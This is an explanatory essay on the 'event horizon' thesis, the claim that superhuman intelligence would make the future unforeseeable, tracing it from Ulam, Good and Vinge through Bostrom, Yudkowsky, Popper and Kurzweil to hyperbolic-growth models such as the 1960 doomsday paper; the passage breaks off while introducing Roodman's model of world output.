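# The event horizon idea in technological forecasting: whether one event could make the future impossible to foresee

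## What the event horizon idea claims and where it came from

The event horizon thesis is the claim that people living before superhuman intelligence exists cannot predict what will happen after it does. The name comes from the event horizon of a black hole, the surface past which an outside observer cannot see.

Superhuman intelligence here means a mind, or a system of minds, that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The thesis ties the limit of foresight to one development, the trigger event, whether that development is five years away or five hundred. This is a stronger claim than the common view that the distant future is uncertain. A second borrowed term, "singularity", usually appears alongside "event horizon". In this literature, a singularity is a transition in human history after which earlier models fail. The two terms refer to different parts of a black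 hole, and they suggest different reasons why a forecast might fail.

### The physics behind the comparison

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula gives no finite value. A simple example is 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero and has no value at zero. General relativity, the modern theory of gravity, predicts such a point at the centre of a black hole. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry, in the models the whole mass occupies an infinitesimal volume, so its attraction approaches infinity at close range. Most physicists take this as a sign that the theory is being used outside the range where it applies.

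The event horizon lies further out. *The Singularity* (Brand, 1999) explains it through escape velocity, the speed an object needs to escape a mass for good. At a distance r from a mass M, that speed is √(2GM/r), where G is the gravitational constant. It rises as r shrinks, and at r = 2GM/c² it equals the speed of light, c. Nothing travels faster than light, so no signal from inside that radius can get out. For the mass of the Sun, the radius is about three kilometres. This derivation uses Newton's mechanics, but general relativity gives the same radius for a non-rotating black hole.

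General relativity need not break down at a black hole's event horizon. The stretching force on a falling body grows roughly as M/r³, where M is the black hole's mass and r is the distance from its centre, so the force is finite at the horizon. It becomes infinite only at the central singularity, where the theory fails for every observer. The theory can still describe the region just inside the horizon, but an outside observer can't receive signals from there.

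The singularity fits forecasting more closely than the event horizon does. Nobody receives signals from the future, whether or not it contains superhuman minds. Forecasters work from models of how societies and technologies change, and the thesis is that those models stop working. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who gave the thesis its usual form, explained in 1998 that he had taken "singularity" from general relativity to mean a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. He did not mean that anything becomes infinite, and he conceded that the word's greatest weakness was to suggest this. The term "event horizon" adds an observer on the near side and a boundary with a definite location.

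Writers on technology use "event horizon" in two senses. The first, which is the one the event horizon thesis uses, is a limit to what people can foresee. Brand has this sense in mind when he complains that people treat events a few decades off as "not just unknown, but unknowable". *Event Horizon Thesis*, a short LessWrong wiki entry written by steven0461 in 2012, defines the thesis by comparing the view past the singularity with the view into a black hole. The second sense is a point of no return, since whatever crosses the horizon cannot come back. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared that humanity was already "past the event horizon", yet he described most of the path ahead as lit. Fortune (2025) took the horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. In Altman's usage, a society could pass a point of no return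 and still have a good view of what lies ahead.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

Vinge traced the word "singularity" to a remark in an obituary of John von Neumann, who helped to found game theory and modern computing and died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote the obituary for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

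Ulam's account of the conversation is one sentence, between a remark on the future of abstract science and another on von Neumann's sense of humour. Ulam did not give von Neumann's exact words, and his sentence does not make clear which of the two men chose "singularity". In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described the first draft as "written in haste". The sentence is good evidence that the two men discussed the idea, but weak evidence for any theory that von Neumann held about it.

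"Essential singularity" is also a technical term that both mathematicians knew. The function e^(1/x), taken over the complex numbers, has an essential singularity at zero. As x approaches zero, the function approaches neither a fixed value nor infinity. In any neighbourhood of zero, however small, it comes arbitrarily close to every complex number. This would be a better image of unpredictability than 1/x, whose size grows steadily as x approaches zero. But Ulam gave no hint that either man intended the technical meaning, and "essential" may be only the everyday adjective.

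The statistician I. J. Good added an element absent from Ulam's sentence, a mind smarter than a human one. Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and, with a little more effort, one with that of a baby Newton. People could educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage, he expected explosive development in science.

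Good made the argument more precise three years later, defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", in a passage that *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes at length. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design still better ones, a process Good called an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

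Good (1965) had already mentioned a limit to foresight, in passing, in the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He expected a theory of the brain to explain part of the first machine's behaviour. But machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Good thought he could say something useful about the first ultraintelligent machine and declined to guess only about the design of its successors, so his limit falls one generation later than Vinge's.

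Vinge made that limit the main point. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first speaking of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. Omni magazine published his piece of about 900 words in January 1983, and his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists it as his first attempt at the subject in print. In it he described the coming transition as "impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was comparing the transition to the centre of a black hole, so a later writer changed the comparison to the horizon.

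He then put the idea into fiction. In stories that Brand dates to 1984–86, a few people spend a period sealed off from time and emerge to find that everyone else has vanished. They piece together records and learn that innovations that once took years had begun arriving in months and then in days. The records then stop, so the characters can follow the acceleration up to that point but have no idea what came next.

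Vinge gave the fullest early statement of the idea in a paper at the VISION-21 Symposium, which NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He defined the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality ...". The phrase "event horizon" does not appear in the paper. The nearest equivalent is an "opaque wall" across the future, which Vinge said science-fiction writers had begun to feel.

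Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence in this paper but distinguished his own view from it. He read von Neumann as still thinking of normal progress. On that reading, foresight fails because everything speeds up, and no particular invention need be responsible. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. By attributing the failure of foresight to one kind of invention, he gave the thesis a trigger event.

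### Three claims and three schools

By the late 1990s people were using "singularity" to mean several different things. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson describes trying to force a closer examination in 1998 by inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week discussion followed on an email list.

One of the thirteen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, pointed out that the word "singularity" covered three separate claims. Verticality is the claim that technological change becomes so fast that its curve is nearly vertical. Superintelligence is the claim that superhuman intelligence arrives. Unpredictability is the claim that nobody can know beforehand what the world will be like afterwards. Bostrom thought that Vinge believed all three but could not tell whether all three were part of the definition.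 If the first two came true and the third failed, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or one whose nature Vinge had mistaken.

Any one of the claims can hold without the others. Superhuman minds might emerge over decades and change the world no faster than earlier technologies did. Change might become very fast through better manufacturing, without superhuman minds. A society could also become unpredictable to its ancestors without either. SF Encyclopedia mentions the suggestion that life with the internet and mobile phones is already beyond what earlier versions of the same culture could have predicted. A steep growth curve, or a machine that beats every human at some test, therefore supports one claim, but Unpredictability needs a separate argument. Bostrom doubted that it followed from the other two.

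In his 1998 reply, Vinge called verticality only a plausible side effect of superhuman intelligence. His own idea rested on two claims: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible outcome if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The second claim is milder than what he told Wired in 1995, in an interview excerpted by Elon University, where he called things "completely unknowable" past the singularity. Because "less understandable" allows for degrees, an objection that refutes the 1995 version may not refute the 1998 one. Vinge said his intuition still favoured the stronger version.

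The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) instead sorted the arguments into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive. | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
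| Event Horizon | Human brains have produced all progress so far; once technology improves on them, the future will differ in kind. | Only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman one could know what it would do, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable. | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | Minds that technology has made smarter can improve that technology, which closes a feedback loop. | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence climbs rapidly until it is far above the human level. | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

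The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky argued that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim because the forecaster is trying to outguess a mind smarter than any human. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, under which progress would stop following the old curve and run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. Kurzweil can give a year for the singularity, 2045 according to the Alignment Forum, because he trusts the curve to continue.

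The Event Horizon also conflicts with the Intelligence Explosion, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out. The Intelligence Explosion is the claim that intelligence will surge until it nears physical limits, which is a prediction about minds smarter than our own. If the future after the trigger event is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can justify that prediction either.

Individual authors don't fit neatly into one school. Vinge based his thirty-year forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which is an Accelerating Change argument, and took the idea of runaway machine intelligence from Good. This was consistent with the event horizon thesis because he used the hardware trend only to estimate when the trigger event would happen, not to predict the world afterwards. The thesis allows forecasts up to the trigger event, including forecasts of its date.

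These distinctions separate four views of the thesis. Vinge and his followers hold that superhuman intelligence itself would make the future impossible to foresee, because people cannot predict what a better mind will think of. Others think change could become too fast for anyone to foresee what comes next. Bostrom and like-minded critics expect forecasts to become less certain after the trigger event but to remain possible. Some doubt that any single event changes everything at once, since a new technology reaches different people, industries and places at different times.

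## The view that superhuman intelligence closes off the future

In Vinge's view, how far people can see ahead depends on who does the inventing. Vinge supplied most of the argument in his 1993 paper and left one step unstated. Put in order, it has four steps:

1. Human minds have made all technological progress so far.
2. When people succeed in forecasting that progress, it is because they think much like the people who will make it. They can guess what an engineer will try and what a company will pay for.
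3. A mind that outperforms the best humans would also be better at invention, so it would take over the work. Good's intelligence explosion would follow, with each generation of minds arriving sooner than the one before.
4. From then on the inventors would think unlike any human forecaster, and more so with each generation. Models made for a world of human inventors would fail.

The second step is unstated and can be challenged. Many good forecasts don't model anyone's mind. For instance, the hardware curve behind Vinge's own thirty-year forecast doesn't depend on a theory of how chip designers think. A defender can reply that the curve stayed smooth because it reflects the combined efforts of human designers, who worked at human speed and answered to human investors. With different designers, there would be little reason to trust the trend. This reply works for trends in technology but is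 weaker against forecasts based on physics, such as the forecast that no message will travel faster than light.

### The comparison with animals

Vinge thought the evolutionary past offered the best analogy. Animals can solve problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. If the climate turns cold, for example, much of a species may die before the thick-coated survivors spread. Humans can imagine a longer winter and build a shelter before it comes. Vinge estimated that this ability to simulate events mentally lets people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He argued that machines running the same kind of simulation at much higher speeds would begin a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

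In slides for a later talk, Vinge (2005) listed other precedents, including fire, agriculture and the printing press, and judged the rise of humankind perhaps the closest. Fire and printing gave the human mind new powers, whereas the rise of humankind put a new kind of mind in charge, one whose actions no chimpanzee could have foreseen.

But a mind could be faster than ours without being stranger, and Vinge himself drew this distinction. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that runs at high speed. To show how powerful even this would be, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A prisoner could work on an escape plan for a year while about half a minute passed for the masters. "Strong superhumanity" would be a mind of a better kind. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed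 and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. The implied answer is no, unless the dog's mind were cleverly rewired first.

This distinction weakens the animal comparison. The change from natural selection to human thought brought a new kind of mind as well as a faster one. The change to machines, as Vinge described it, is mainly a gain in speed, which alone gives only weak superhumanity. A society of very fast human-like minds could advance centuries beyond everyone else within a month, but a historian could still recognise its members' ambitions and quarrels. When Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's idea on an email list, the programmer Hal Finney added that machine simulations could also be larger, more detailed and more realistic than anything a human mind can hold. This would be an advantage beyond speed, although it is closer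 to having a better tool than to being a better kind of mind.

Vinge therefore needs strong superhumanity to show that the future is closed to us. He admitted that it was hard to say precisely what this would be like, but suggested that such minds could exchange thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit a problem. He argued that our ideas of good and evil assume separate, unchanging minds that communicate slowly. Much forecasting depends on the same assumption. Election forecasts depend on voters still being distinct people on polling day, and economic forecasts depend on buyers not merging with sellers. The possibility that this assumption will stop holding is the paper's best reason to expect human models to fail, but it requires Vinge to know something about minds that are supposed to be beyond our knowledge.

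Finney tested a popular version of the analogy, in which a superhuman mind is to a human as a human is to an insect. He argued that insects probably understand nothing at all, so the analogy should instead consider whether their built-in model of the world works on people. A butterfly's model works fairly well, since the butterfly avoids large animals, including people with nets. Finney concluded that humans might likewise predict a few simple things about superhuman minds without coming close to understanding them. This offers limited reassurance, because an insect's instincts fit dangers that its ancestors met and are little help against a newly invented insecticide.

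Vinge also cited as evidence an "opaque wall" across the future that his fellow science-fiction writers had begun to feel. "Hard" science-fiction writers, who try to work out in detail what technology could do, had once set their most fantastic inventions millions of years ahead. Now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. Even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to belong to a time after humans. Comic-book writers told him they worried about how to show anything spectacular once ordinary technology could produce every visible effect.

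These reports are better evidence about fiction than about forecasting, because a story, unlike a forecast, needs characters readers can follow. Damien Sullivan, who took part in the 1998 debate with Finney and colleagues, imagined human beings dissolving into a soup of thinking abilities. He observed that a novelist couldn't write about such a change, while an economist might record only a modest rise in national output.

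### Why predicting a better mind would take a better mind

The LessWrong entry by steven0461 includes a formal argument for the thesis. If you could always predict what a superhuman mind would do, you could solve any problem by working out that mind's answer and offering it as your own. You would then perform as well as the superhuman mind at everything, so you would be superhuman yourself. Since you are not, you cannot always predict what such a mind would do.

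The argument holds as long as "predict" means predicting in time to use the answer. With enough paper and centuries, a person could work through a computer program by hand, but the result would come too late. Time may be the only obstacle to predicting what a weakly superhuman mind will do.

It follows that you cannot predict some of the mind's choices. If you could predict its answer to a particular problem, you could match it on that problem. So when it beats you by making a better choice, you could not have reliably predicted that choice. For a mind that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, such choices include many designs, proofs and strategies.

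Some of what a superhuman mind does may still be predictable. On problems where people already find the best answer, it will presumably give the same one. And as steven0461 pointed out, if you know its goals, you can predict that it will probably achieve them even if you can't say how, just as a novice can expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without foreseeing the moves. How much people can predict therefore depends on whether they can know the mind's goals, and the formal argument has no bearing on that.

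The argument also applies between humans. You can't predict a better physicist's next theory in detail, or you would already have it. People manage despite this because the physicist publishes the theory and others learn it.

### Popper and the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that the growth of knowledge is enough to limit foresight. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, he attacked the belief that history follows laws from which one could predict its course. He reasoned that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and that no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history.

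The second premise is the important one. Anyone who could fully predict a theory that scientists will first reach in 2050 would already have the theory, so it would not be a discovery of 2050. Popper claimed more generally that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results, and he extended this claim to societies of predictors. He accepted that economists, for example, could still predict what would happen under stated conditions. People can also predict that a discovery will happen without knowing what it will contain, as Vinge tried to do with superhuman intelligence.

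Popper's argument applies to any society that keeps learning, with or without superhuman minds. Nobody in 1900 could have set out quantum mechanics or foreseen the transistor, which physicists later built with its help. Taken alone, the argument shows that every age has a limit on what it can foresee, which counts against tying that limit to a single event.

Popper's argument still gives Vinge some support, because the limit it describes matters more when new knowledge shapes more of what happens. If superhuman minds made a century's worth of discoveries in the next year, much of what happened that year would depend on things nobody knows yet. But this would be a larger version of an old problem, and enough human scientists might cause it too.

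Vinge goes further than Popper in expecting that unaided humans would find superhuman discoveries hard or impossible to grasp even after they were made. By contrast, people who could not have predicted quantum mechanics in 1900 could learn it from a textbook in 1950. Popper's argument does not support Vinge's further claim, so Vinge has to rest it on strong superhumanity.

Participants in the 1998 debate touched on the same difference. Michael Lorrey, writing to Finney and colleagues, held that the singularity is only the horizon of a particular observer's vision. As people raise their own intelligence they see further, so the horizon recedes and nobody ever reaches it. Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would be right to regard the change as a horizon, but he still preferred "singularity". He wrote that the flexible human mind could adapt to past technological horizons,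 whereas he expected a change more like the one from a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, to a human. He also thought "horizon" suggested that the same person arrives on the far side. One could call a child an enhanced embryo, he observed, but the change is too large for the metaphor to fit.

### The narrower claim of 1998

In his 1998 replies to Hanson's commentators, Vinge proposed the milder wording "less understandable" instead of "unknowable". People in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that machines could equal human minds, but the commentators more often accepted that possibility and doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's claim that any creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in a general way, though perhaps slowly.

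Vinge had also come to find a less alien kind of superhuman mind plausible. Its self-aware part might be no deeper than a human intellect, with a vast system of unconscious processes doing the rest of the thinking. Such a mind would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge called this "fairly imaginable", since most of what goes on in a human mind is probably unconscious too.

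Sullivan thought that this description already fitted large companies. A chief executive's decisions draw on more processing than any one person could do, and he had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. He concluded that, as far as superhuman accomplishments go, the singularity had already happened or was under way. If companies count as superhuman minds, the trigger event is in the past and people have kept making forecasts, some of them good. The thesis therefore holds only if the minds it describes differ from organisations in some way that affects forecasting, as Vinge's merging and dividing selves might.

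On 16 September Vinge restated his claims to the email list and added that they left open what the later world would be like. He then ranked the possible outcomes by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff, meaning a sudden transition to superhuman intelligence, through networks of many small processors. The second was no singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification, which raises human ability through interfaces, networks or biology, tied for third with "Metaman", in which a worldwide network of people and machines becomes the superhuman entity. Vinge expected Metaman to arrive very gently, and recalled someone in a conference audience in 1982 saying that it had happened centuries ago.

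Some of these outcomes threaten foresight more than others. A gentle transition would give people time to observe the new minds and revise their models, while a very hard one might be over before they could do so. In his replies to the commentators, Vinge wrote that if the takeoff was soft, speculating about superhuman minds would be "a matter of life and death", but such speculation could save lives only if some of it was likely to be right.

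On 7 September, Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that it was hard to object much to the new wording. After Vinge's post of 16 September, Hanson gave up, telling Finney and colleagues, "O.K. Uncle." He said he had tried to focus the debate on one concept, Vinge's, and it seemed to amount to "big changes will come when we get superhumans". He complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast change would follow, but did not count them as part of the concept and was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them.

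Hanson's criticism is reasonable because Vinge gave no measure of understandability, so it is hard to say what observation could disprove the milder claim. That claim still conflicts with some views, such as that superhuman intelligence would be one more invention like the printing press. But it no longer includes the idea that critics had most wanted to dispute, that nobody can forecast what comes afterwards.

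### A future without superhuman minds

Nine years later, Vinge used the strong wording again. In February 2007 he gave a talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. He described events past the singularity as "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm" (Vinge, 2007). He said this made long-term thinking impractical almost by definition, so he devoted the talk to the case where the singularity does not happen.

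In this version of the future, which Vinge called the "Age of Failed Dreams", nobody ever gets the software right. Projects that try to use more powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly. Demand for better chips falls, and manufacturers slow down even though physics would allow further improvement.

A rule that Vinge had suggested in 1998 would explain such a failure. Under "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, so each doubling of hardware power adds the same amount to what the software can do. If hardware power doubles every two years, software improves only linearly. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, and admitted that he had no measure of software's "effectiveness".

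Vinge sketched three scenarios extending tens of thousands of years ahead: a return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, a peaceful golden age, and a "Wheel of Time" in which civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He feared that the cycles were much more plausible than the golden age. By contrast, when he asked in 1993 what would happen "a month or two" after superhuman intelligence arrived, he answered that he had only analogies. He thought superhuman minds limited foresight far more than distance in time did.

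Vinge thought he could describe the three possibilities, but he did not claim to know which would happen, and he repeatedly said "Who knows?" in the talk. Popper's argument suggests that describing them might be easier in a stagnant world, because a society that has nearly stopped learning will make fewer discoveries that could upset a forecast. Vinge still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

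### Jack Clark's restatement

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, restated the idea with a different trigger event, an AI system able to build its own successor with no human involved. He gave this a chance of about 60% by the end of 2028, and 30% for 2027. He expected such a system to take the world into a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". The essay's closing part is titled "Staring into the black hole".

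Most of Clark's evidence concerns engineering. In one Anthropic test, the company's models try to speed up a program that trains a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. Clark did not think AI could yet invent radical new ideas, so he gave 2027 lower odds. But he argued that AI might not need such ideas, because most progress in the field comes from scaling systems up and fixing what breaks.

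This trigger event is weaker than Vinge's. A system that did ordinary human engineering very fast, in thousands of copies, would be weakly superhuman at most, and Vinge's dog example suggests that speed alone does not produce a better kind of mind. The future would become impossible to foresee only if some later successor thought in ways that people could not follow. Clark expected repeated self-improvement to make AI systems much smarter than their supervisors, but his evidence is mainly about whether the process can start. His forecast has the advantage of a deadline. He wrote that if no such system exists by the end of 2028, this will have revealed a fundamental deficiency in the present approach to AI. Even if one does exist by then, people will still have to find out whether their forecasts stop working.

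Clark also made forecasts beyond the trigger event. In the same essay, he warned about errors in aligning AI systems with their makers' intentions. If an alignment method is 99.9% accurate in each generation and its errors compound, its accuracy after n generations is 0.999ⁿ, or about 95% after 50 and 61% after 500. He also expected companies with many computers and few employees to trade increasingly with one another.

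Clark went further in a lecture at Oxford on 20 May, *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* (2026). He gave dated predictions for the world up to December 2028, when he expected AI systems to design their own successors. If self-improvement happened, he said, anything he might predict "would sound truly crazy". He then predicted, without giving dates, that a machine economy would separate from the human one, that robots would suddenly mature, and that what used to take ten years would take one. Vinge had likewise written to Finney and colleagues in 1998 that he liked to speculate about the world after superhuman intelligence, "usually after acknowledging that I shouldn't have any business doing so".

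## The view that the speed of change limits foresight

A prediction horizon is the date beyond which a given forecaster does no better than someone with no special knowledge. Some futurists think this date is getting closer to the present because society is changing faster, whether people or machines do the inventing. On this view, foresight could shrink even without superhuman minds, as Vinge took von Neumann to believe, and no single event has to trigger it.

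The Australian writer Damien Broderick called the coming change "the Spike", after the shape of a graph of accelerating progress against time, and published a book of that name in 1997. In Hanson's 1998 discussion, Broderick described the Spike as a barrier to confidently anticipating future technologies, and said that estimates of its date and steepness remained elusive. He also described the researcher Anders Sandberg's idea of a "Wall", after which the world becomes too weird for people to predict or understand much of it. Broderick regarded the Wall as a side effect of human ignorance that implied nothing about what the later world would contain. He thought the laws of physics and the rules of game theory might still be some guide to that world.

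The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave this view its best-known form in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he defined the singularity as a future period of change so fast and deep that it would transform human life irreversibly. But in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) wrote that seeing past the event horizon is "difficult rather than impossible". He thought people could make meaningful statements about the world after the singularity, just as physicists can about the inside of a black hole.

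Alexander Chislenko, another participant in the 1998 discussion, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because a horizon depends on the observer and keeps moving. He argued that most people have no working model of how their civilisation develops, so the future is already unpredictable for them, while large research organisations might build better models than anyone had before. If Chislenko was right, two people living in the same year can have different prediction horizons, and no event can mark the limit of foresight for everyone.

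### A horizon measured in doublings

Suppose that a model of society stays useful until the economy has doubled in size, because by then too many of its assumptions are out of date. At an annual growth rate g, the economy doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, so the model would stay useful for about 20 years at 3.5% growth and about 2.6 years at 30%. The lower rate is close to recent experience, since *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) estimates that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019.

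The choice of one doubling is arbitrary. Some models fail much sooner, and a forecast based on the law of gravity doesn't fail at all. But if a model works only until the economy has grown by a certain amount, it will fail sooner when growth is faster. A horizon of 2.6 years is shorter than the time it takes to train a doctor, so people would have to make many ordinary plans without knowing what conditions to expect.

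The illustration also shows a gap in the argument. Exponential growth has a constant rate, so every doubling takes the same time. Forecasters in an economy that grew at 3.5% a year forever would always have about 20 years of foresight. Foresight shrinks only if the growth rate rises. Kurzweil argued in his book that the rate itself grows exponentially over the long run. Growth of that kind keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite, whereas hyperbolic growth becomes infinite on a date that one can calculate.

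### How hyperbolic growth reaches infinity

In exponential growth, a population N adds a fixed percentage each year, so dN/dt = rN. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rises in proportion to the population, which gives

dN/dt = kN²

where k is a constant. To solve this, divide both sides by N². The left side becomes the rate at which 1/N falls, and the right side is just k. So 1/N falls in a straight line from its starting value 1/N₀:

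1/N = 1/N₀ − kt

Turning both sides over gives

N = N₀ / (1 − kN₀t)

The denominator reaches zero at t* = 1/(kN₀), and N grows without limit as that moment approaches.

The same solution can also be written as N = 1/(k(t* − t)), where t* − t is the time remaining, so N doubles each time the remaining time halves. If 64 years remain, the first doubling takes 32 years, the next 16, the next 8, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 64 years.

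Under the assumption that a model lasts for one doubling, a forecaster 64 years before t* can see 32 years ahead, and one 8 years before t* can see 4. Each sees half of the remaining distance, so nobody before t* can see as far as t*. This is the only case in which speed alone produces something like an event horizon, a fixed date that nobody can see past beforehand.

### The doomsday paper of 1960

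In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a paper in Science titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. The three argued that people differ from flies because they can communicate, which lets them form coalitions and share inventions. A larger population might therefore deal with nature more effectively and grow faster per head.

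They tested the idea on 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the curve derived above. The typical deviation from the estimates was about 7%. The decimal date 2026.87 falls on 13 November 2026, with a stated uncertainty of 5.5 years. The choice of an exact day was a joke, according to Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

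The table compares the formula's values at the start of each year with rounded figures for the actual population.

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Annual growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | 46.9 billion | 8.1 billion | 26% |

For decades after the formula was published in 1960, world population was higher than it predicted. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 piece in Science was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found the population still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. By 2000 the formula's figure was about 12% too high, and by 2020 it was more than three times the actual population.

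But as Roodman notes, the growth rate had already peaked, at 2.1% a year in 1968, and it has since fallen by half. In the formula, the rate passes 2.1% in about 1980 and keeps rising. This helps explain why later writers disagree about when the formula failed. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the start of the divergence to soon after 1960, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts clear evidence of it in the late 1970s. On a chart of total population, the break becomes visible only around 2000, so anyone who checked only the total could have gone on trusting the formula for more than thirty years after its central assumption stopped holding.

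That assumption was that growth per head rises with population. Inventions kept spreading, as von Foerster and his colleagues had expected, but families stopped turning the gains into more children. Roodman points out that birth rates have fallen across most of the world even as many people have become better off. A physics blog post, *End of the world in 2026?*, attributes the failure to the model's lack of any limit on resources, but shortage is a poor explanation of what happened.

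The three authors didn't expect an infinite population. Their subtitle made the date conditional on the population growing as it had for two thousand years, and they used the prediction to argue for cutting the average family to just over two children. Still, they defended the extrapolation as modest because doomsday lay only 4% beyond the period covered by their data. That was true in years, but the population would have to double infinitely many times between 1960 and doomsday, and the number of doublings matters more for whether a society still resembles the one in the data.

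### What a formula's infinity means

A formula that goes to infinity on a certain date has stopped describing the world at some earlier time. It does not follow that anything special happens on the date. Yakovenko's own fit shows this well. He found that a nearly hyperbolic curve matched population from 1700 to 2000, with infinity in 2030. To fit the later data, he replaced the straight line for 1/N with one that bends before it reaches zero:

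1/N = √((t* − t)² + τ²) / C

Here C sets the scale and τ, about 32 years, sets how early the bend begins. The two curves are almost the same far from t*, including in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, but very different in the twenty-first. The new one peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and then declines. This peak isn't a safe forecast either, because it is only 2% above the 2023 population, so growth would have to stop almost at once.

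*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. It starts from an equation in which growth per head is proportional to e^(Ky), where y is the population and K is the strength of the feedback. It then gets the hyperbola by replacing e^(Ky) with 1 + Ky, which is accurate only when Ky is small. But y becomes large near the date when the hyperbola reaches infinity, so the approximation fails in the period that people most want to know about. The full equation still explodes, and rises even faster, so the hyperbola's date would be unreliable even if the feedback never weakened.

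Chislenko wrote that futurists kept paying most attention to a quantity that was about to peak, and that each time all of history looked like preparation for its explosive growth. They looked first at population, then at energy use, then at expansion into space, and finally at computer memory and speed. He recalled working out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years.

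### Roodman's model of world output

Economic output is a harder case, because its growth has slowed less than population growth has. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimated how the growth rate of world output has depended on its level since 10,000 BCE. His model can be written informally as

growth rate of Y = sYᴮ + δ + random shocks

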